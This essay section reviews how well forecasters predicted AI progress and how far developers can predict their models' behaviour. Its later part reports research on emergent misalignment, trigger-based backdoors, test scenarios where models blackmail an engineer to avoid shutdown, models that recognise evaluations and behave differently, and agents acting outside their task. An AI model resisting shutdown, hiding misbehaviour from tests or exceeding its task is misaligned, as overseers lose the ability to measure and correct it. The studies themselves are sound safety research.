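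The number of years also depends on who does the research. Small teams of people wrote the chess programs. If AI systems had done the same work ten times as fast, the 49 years would have become about five. A self-taught program such as AlphaZero passes through the whole human range in a single training run, so the historical record measures how long people took to discover such methods.

AI has recently progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems on which most people would score below 50%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, although none solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several had perfect scores, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research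 questions, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, it was 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

That is about five years from below the average person to beyond the best competitors. Other abilities are moving more slowly. In the same Planned Obsolescence article, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra found that in August 2026 AI agents were still clearly unable to organise a wedding for 100 guests on their own. Grace had argued that if many skills cross the human range at different times, overall ability will rise gradually even if some skills cross it quickly. This fits the uneven progress so far, but it is not very reassuring if the skills that cross early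 are the ones AI research needs.

### Forecasting test scores

Forecasters of chess and Go had to predict one ability at a time, whereas forecasters of general AI usually predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many of them have predicted scores that were too low.

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. He describes the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Both scores were far outside the range they had thought likely. The forecasters slightly underestimated progress in understanding video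 and slightly overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool the system.

These forecasters were not careless. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected AI to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and AI reached that level three years early. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. The 2022 score was higher than three-quarters of the outcomes that Samotsvety considered possible for 2026.

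The forecast of 12.7% was far too low partly because of an accident of timing. Google's result of 50.3% came out on the day the forecast closed. The previous record was only about 7%, so if the forecast had closed a day earlier, it would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in large jumps, a forecast for a particular date can be badly wrong in either direction.

Steinhardt did better the next year, when he published his own forecasts with his reasoning. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the score on MATH fell near the middle of his range, and the score on MMLU was somewhat above the middle. He had listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated what each would add. He identified most of them, but forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus did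 slightly better than his. So some specialists could forecast a year ahead once they had adjusted to the faster pace.

A larger test was a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI: its scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the IMO by 2025. On average, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. For the IMO, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

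The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI results are still weaker evidence than they seem, because better language models contributed to all of them. Someone who underestimated language models would have got all four wrong.

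### The olympiad disagreement

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected fairly smooth progress in AI, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed about that time would settle, and found one in the IMO. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

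Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought it unlikely. By the rule Christiano proposed, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One reader objected that even this was too much, because neither had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Christiano also stressed that the bet was a poor test of extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a very abrupt takeoff from about 30% to about 50%.

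### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters have been too optimistic. The best-known recent case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They later clarified that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought it more likely than not to take longer.

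The scenario's predictions are easy to check because many of them are specific numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its prediction for OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months.

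*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. The scenario's clearest wrong predictions by then were about people and governments. China had not merged its AI projects into one, the leading companies' security was weaker than predicted, and a survey had not found the expected rise in public attention to AI.

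METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario, when three months earlier it had been well behind. Much of the change came from the new estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

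The people behind the scenario also graded its predictions for 2025, and found that progress ran at 58% to 84% of the predicted pace, depending on how they averaged the results. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had thought the scenario too fast, its creators moved to longer estimates during 2025 and back to shorter ones in early 2026. By November, everyone who contributed to the update expected AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano also expected very rapid progress soon.

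*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also made a forecast that was too early. It sketched AI revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites a March 2026 evaluation whose most generous figure was about $60 billion. But Anthropic's revenue alone reached $17 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The forecast therefore looks early by months rather than years.

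### Which way do the errors lean?

In the largest survey of short-term forecasts, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI than most of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The table shows some of these alongside the earlier forecasts.

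| Quantity | Date | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too slow |
| IMO gold (superforecasters) | By 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, before Tier 4 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Cybench (computer security) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
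| SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Revenue of three AI companies | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | End of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| Overall pace of *AI 2027* | August 2026 | 100% | 70–90% | Too fast |

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. The error was largest in 2021 and 2022 and among people without specialist knowledge. By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely were about right on several benchmarks, but in 2026 they may be underestimating progress again. When Cotra checked her January forecasts in August, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

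Forecasts have more often overestimated how quickly society would respond. The survey on public concern is one example. Another is *AI 2027*, which predicted that China's government and the public would react sooner than they did. Revenue is an important exception, because people have paid for AI sooner than even the optimists expected.

Much of this fits the idea that AI gains most where practice is easy and results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as usual when the results were easy to check, but the true factor seems to be around 20. SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample, since a computer can check those answers too. Still, people seem to have underestimated AI most in the areas that most resemble games.

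### Did extending the trend work again?

In chess and Go, forecasters who extended a trend were wrong by five years at most, while many expert opinions were wrong by decades. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule either. However, most of the tournament's 38 questions were not about AI, and many were about things that change slowly, for which such a rule works well.

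The rule would have missed some of the biggest changes in AI. The trend on MATH was almost flat until the last day, and the IMO had no useful trend. Many people in the 2025 survey expected AI revenue to keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. Percentage scores are especially hard to extrapolate because a system can improve for years while its score stays close to zero, then go from solving almost nothing to nearly everything in little more than a year, as happened on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

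Extrapolating a trend also requires a reliable starting point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use a simple model to predict when AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They measure how many times faster AI makes programming, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the remainder, and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in about May 2028.

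If the present speed-up is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the same calculation gives the autumn of 2027. If it is only 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in a study it considered biased downwards, the calculation gives the spring of 2029. The starting value alone moves the date by about 20 months, even if the doubling time stays at five months. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time would get shorter, so extending the present trend would give a date that is too late.

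## How far can developers predict what their present models will do?

An AI can surprise people in two different ways. It may find a better option than they can, as AlphaGo did with move 37 and as Vinge's principle implies. Or its training may have given it goals and habits that nobody specified exactly, so nobody knows how it will act in situations the training did not cover.

Training can produce surprises even when an AI is no cleverer than its developers, and this already happens with language models. A developer who is wrong about what a model has learned may misjudge both what it will do and what will result. But better tests can reveal what a model has learned, whereas no test would enable a weak chess player to find Deep Blue's moves.

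### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, averaged over a large sample. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) explains that loss falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and α is a constant. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power, so a developer can train several small models and use their losses to estimate that of a much larger one.

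But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't determine which abilities a model will have. Few sentences contain a sum, for example, so a model could become much better at arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss. Forecasts of particular abilities have been much less reliable than forecasts of loss, as the MATH scores of 2022 showed. Developers also can't tell from the loss what a model will do with its abilities.

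Developers can also estimate how often a model will do something rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers. A test with a thousand queries has only a 0.1% chance of producing such an answer, but a billion queries from the public would produce about a thousand.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a small test to larger sets of queries. Each query has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the model nearly always refuses. The highest p in a set rises with the number of queries, and each tenfold increase in that number multiplies −log₁₀(p) by roughly the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁵. Then −log₁₀(p) has fallen from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. If it falls by another sixth, to 4.17, the worst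 of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in 15,000 attempts. At the same rate, the worst of 100,000 will produce it about once in 3,000.

Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on Claude models, using computer-generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Across the tests of the worst query, the method made this error in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

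The method assumes that the test queries resemble the queries people will send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to queries that nobody has sent yet, and it also assumes that those queries come from the same source as the test queries. A developer must also know which behaviour to look for.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found a behaviour they had not been looking for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The team fine-tuned several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw, and none of them pointed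 out the flaw.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as the team expected, and rated the security of its code 15 out of 100. But it also rated its own alignment, or how well it matched human values, at only 40. When the team then asked it about other subjects, it praised the Nazis and recommended that AIs enslave humans. Betley called this "a totally accidental finding", and the team named it emergent misalignment.

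The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did so. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the models learned what kind of assistant would give a user flawed code without a warning.

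After publication, some people said the result was obvious. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, replied that the team had surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and that those researchers had not expected them. *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary that quotes his reply, argues that most people who claimed to have foreseen the result were misremembering. Although the team ran the survey itself, the survey is better evidence than what people remember thinking.

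*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* disputes the name "emergent misalignment". When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model proposed compulsory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers". The paper considers this answer idealistic rather than malicious, and something GPT-4o would never normally say. If it is right, the training made the model less inhibited, not evil. Either way, training on examples of code changed the model's answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

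Researchers have since explained part of the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. They found patterns that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" pattern that could help predict whether a model would misbehave. Training the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

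Bad advice or flawed code may therefore strengthen a type of character the model already learned from stories. Developers can look for the patterns before they release a model. But a model may become misaligned even without malicious examples. *Position* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned. The figure was 4.52% for scatological preferences, close to the 4.01% another team had found with deliberately misaligned code.

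The size of the effect is also hard to predict. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), narrow training on medicine, finance and sport produced misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Evans's team had found no effect in the small GPT-4o mini unless they asked it for code, which suggested that larger models were more vulnerable. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen sets of examples and found no clear relation between model size and the effect. The measured rate also depended on the questions, on who or what judged the answers, and on how bad an answer had to be to count.

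### When good training stays narrow

Although the effects of narrow training can spread too widely, good behaviour learned in training can fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

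They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well. This helped only a little. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better. They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. These were much less like the test, but a small number of them worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios.

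| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples also improved behaviour the most on a separate, broader audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

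How closely a new situation resembles training is a poor guide to how well the training will carry over. The quality of the training examples also mattered a great deal. In one step, Claude rewrote the advice in them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they did most of their experiments on two smaller classes of model.

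Developers also can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from the last stage of training alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values. Even a name can affect behaviour, since Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of Kutasov's scenarios when the AI was called Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

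### Training runs as experiments

OpenAI also has trouble anticipating the results of training, according to its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he calls large training runs experiments and writes that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He adds that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model generalises from its training. He doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI.

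Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, which works well on average but depends on the situations that training covers. They can also build on the good characters in the model's training text. But if they then train it heavily on difficult objectives, it may learn to bend its principles to fit those objectives. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their task, respecting one boundary but not others.

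The essay doesn't specify how often the results of training runs surprise OpenAI, or by how much. But Pachocki is in a position to know, and a company gains little by exaggerating its ignorance of its own products.

### Goals or noise?

If developers can't be sure which goals a model has learned, they need to know whether its failures serve any goal. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal could be very dangerous, but people could predict much of its behaviour once they had identified that goal. Random failures would be hard to predict individually, but they would not work together towards a goal.

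Hägele and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model writes a program ten times and nine versions pass a check. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.9, which is 0.1 below a perfect score. Bias² is therefore 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is 90%. If all ten versions fail, bias² is 1, the variance is 0 and error-incoherence is 0%.

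Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on knowledge questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Even on the same question, variance caused more of the errors in long attempts than in short ones, although both were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

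Larger models were not consistently more or less coherent. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical curve step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The team concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

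Error-incoherence can rise when a model improves. In the example of the program, it equals the pass rate, so a model that went from passing 50% of the time to 90% would become more incoherent. This probably doesn't explain the effect of long reasoning, because the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest.

A more serious limit is that most of the tasks had a known right answer, and the team did not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. They accept that if training did reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models became more capable. Bostrom is concerned with this case, in which a capable system pursues a goal its designers specified badly. Varied actions also don't prove that an agent has no goal, because it can pursue one goal in different ways, just as two strong chess engines often choose different moves.

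Random failures are easier to manage in some respects, because developers can estimate their rate and reduce the variance by averaging several answers to a question. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message usually can't go back and average over other attempts.

### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

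Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it wrongly suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, the rate in real use will be 4.5%, more than 20 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise.

Betley's team trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that these models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but behaved normally otherwise. A test without the trigger would therefore miss the problem completely. Signs that a model is in a real situation rather than a test could act as a trigger in the same way, even if no developer intended it.

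A model can also look worse than it is because it suspects a scenario is artificial. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. A high rate of misbehaviour in an artificial scenario may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary work.

To find out how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers need to change that suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes too. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its internal activity to make it less aware of being evaluated. Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler, but Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing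 out its reasoning, so a model might suspect a test without leaving any visible sign.

### How regular is ordinary behaviour?

Most of the failures described here come from experiments that researchers designed to produce them. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave the answers that its fine-tuned version became known for. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

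Models have also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test and related scenarios, and Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved models' scores on all ten kinds of failure it worked on, including deception and privacy violations, without making the models less capable. This is good evidence that developers can correct a failure once they can measure it. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has measured, since Kutasov's team raised a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

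Developers can predict a good deal about how a model will handle everyday requests, because they can observe millions of similar ones. They have less evidence about how it will behave when they give it new tools, longer tasks or other AIs to work with. Pachocki expects more capable systems to face situations increasingly unlike those in their training, so the regular behaviour developers see now may not continue in future uses.
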